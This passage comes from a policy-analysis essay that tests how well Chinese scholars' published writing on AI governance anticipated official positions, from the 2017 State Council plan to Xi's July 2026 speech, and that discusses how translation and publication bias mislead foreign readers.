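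Mokry concludes that scholars and think tanks influenced only about a quarter of the official changes in the two areas she studied most closely, global governance and China's role in its region. In some other cases, the government spoke first and the experts followed. Several changes never appeared in the experts' work, including some on internet governance and UN reform, which are both close to AI policy.

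She found 36 cases of influence by university scholars. In 67% of them, the scholars were close to the state and the state was open to their advice. No case involved both scholars who were distant from the state and a state that was not open to their advice. Because these figures cover only successes, they don't show how likely a well-connected scholar is to succeed.

The same gap affects a forecaster's overall result. Mokry's quarter roughly corresponds to the 60% in the invented example, but no figure corresponds to the 30%. If experts wrote just as often about positions the government never adopted, reading their work would not improve a forecast.

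Mokry also notes that scholars can influence officials in ways that don't appear in published texts, and that her study covers the government's statements about foreign policy, which may differ from its actions.

### "Human control" from 2017 to 2026

"Human control" is an apparent success for the scholars. Xue's committee wrote in its 2021 ethical norms that AI should always be under human control, and Xi used almost the same words in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

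The idea was already official before the committee existed, though. The State Council had called for safe and controllable AI in its 2017 plan, and the committee repeated this in its 2019 principles. The 2021 norms are hard to classify as scholarship or policy, since scholars drafted them for a ministry. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China also asked developers to keep AI under human control, so by 2026 Xi had official wording to draw on.

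Scholars anticipated official policy better on nuclear weapons. Zeng Yi's Security Council speech and the Tsinghua–Brookings statement both set out the principle that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons before Xi endorsed it in November 2024. A prediction based on either text that China would accept the principle would have been correct, whatever led Beijing to accept it.

But the same words can refer to different things. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy and notes that its meaning varies widely, from political control to cybersecurity. The 2021 norms let a customer withdraw from an AI service, the nuclear principle concerns a single decision, and in the Science paper that Xue signed, the concern is systems nobody can stop. A chatbot that always complies with censorship is controllable in the political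 sense, but it might still be very hard to control in other ways. Counting uses of the phrase would therefore exaggerate how far officials have adopted the scholars' concerns.

### The plenum, the Politburo and Xi's speech

In July 2024 a plenum, or full meeting, of the party's Central Committee adopted the goal of a system to supervise AI safety. It did not adopt the main demands of the Science paper, published two months earlier, on safety budgets and safety cases. Scholars who wanted more attention to safety anticipated the direction of policy but not its content. The paper probably came too late to have much influence on the decision, since drafting one normally takes many months.

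The match was closer in April 2025, when the Politburo called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response at a study session. That February, CnAISDA's founding document had proposed early warnings about dangerous systems. However, Chinese officials plan for floods and epidemics in much the same steps, and the national emergency plan already covered AI, so the Politburo could have taken its list from emergency planners rather than AI scholars.

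Singer and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by naming a test in advance. In June 2025 they wrote that the Shanghai conference that July would show how much influence CnAISDA had within China, based on how seriously top leaders discussed frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed. According to Geopolitechs (2025), the two main results were the WAICO proposal and the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Neither placed a binding safety requirement on Chinese developers, and the company pledges released at the conference were voluntary, so the outcome was closer to failing the test than passing it.

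The action plan also contains a phrase that looks closer to the scholars' work than it is. Xinhua's text of the plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind", in support of spreading AI. Xue's group had applied the idea of a public good to AI safety a year earlier, when it argued for sharing the methods that make AI safe.

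Xi's July 2026 speech made four observations, on openness and innovation, risk and control, the diversity of civilisations, and global governance. On risk, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). Most of this repeats the Politburo's list of April 2025, which was a better predictor of the passage than the Science paper.

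Still, Xi's remark about forestalling loss of control was a success for the scholars. Xue and his co-authors had used the term in a prominent journal two years earlier, when leaders spoke more generally about safety.

Another apparent case of academic writing predicting an official position is less convincing. In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models and scientific exchange. Two months later, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Cai's article would have helped a reader predict Xi's position, but so would Ambassador Zhang Jun's 2023 complaint at the Security Council about Western technology policy.

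Some of the writing that failed to predict official positions came from well-connected people. In an essay published the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to an effective system of AI governance. The institute's status and the timing made the essay look authoritative. But in July Xi stressed the role of the UN and said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance.

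Xi's third observation, that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, was also hard to predict from scholars' work on AI risk. It fits neither Xue's three classes of risk nor Qi Haotian's three levels of military effects. Its obvious forerunner is the leadership's own Global Civilization Initiative of 2023.

### Which texts foreign readers see

Foreign readers see a small and unusual part of what Chinese scholars write. Translators prefer striking texts, so they are more likely to translate an essay about seizing foreign markets or a warning of human extinction than a dull article on certification. If striking proposals are less likely than dull ones to become policy, readers of translations will expect more dramatic changes than actually happen.

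People also look back for early signs after a policy changes, which makes scholars seem better at predicting policy than they were. In the invented example, the ordinary journal carried articles about 36 positions, 12 of which became official. Suppose translators later choose the articles on eight of those 12 positions and on four of the other 24. English readers would then see 12 positions, eight of which became official, and conclude that the journal's success rate is 67% when it is actually 33%.

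The date of a translation can also mislead readers. Pekingnology introduced Xue's interview by noting that US–China talks on AI safety were reportedly planned for mid-September, but Xue had given the interview in July, just after the Shanghai conference. A reader who went by the date of the English text could mistake his comments on Xi's speech for a signal about the talks.

Restricted memos are a more serious problem, because learning Chinese doesn't give readers abroad access to them. A scholar with access to officials may send them an important proposal and never publish it. Published articles include ideas that officials have approved, ignored or never seen, and the text may not show which are which. Some published work also disappears later, as Wang Jisi's 2022 report did.

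Chinese public texts are still worth reading despite these problems. The Loop's *Lost in translation* argues that Western governments were late to understand China's push to make its own semiconductors, although Chinese sources had long signalled it. "Chinese sources" can include official plans as well as scholarship, but the example shows that governments can be slow to recognise a policy when they ignore public texts.

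In a fairer test, researchers would choose the articles before anyone knew the outcome. They could take every article on AI governance that five Chinese journals published in one quarter, record what each proposed, and check two years later which proposals had become official. They would need to do the same for proposals in earlier government documents, to see whether the scholars added anything. This would not reveal the memos, but it would provide the missing rate at which scholars' proposals are not adopted.
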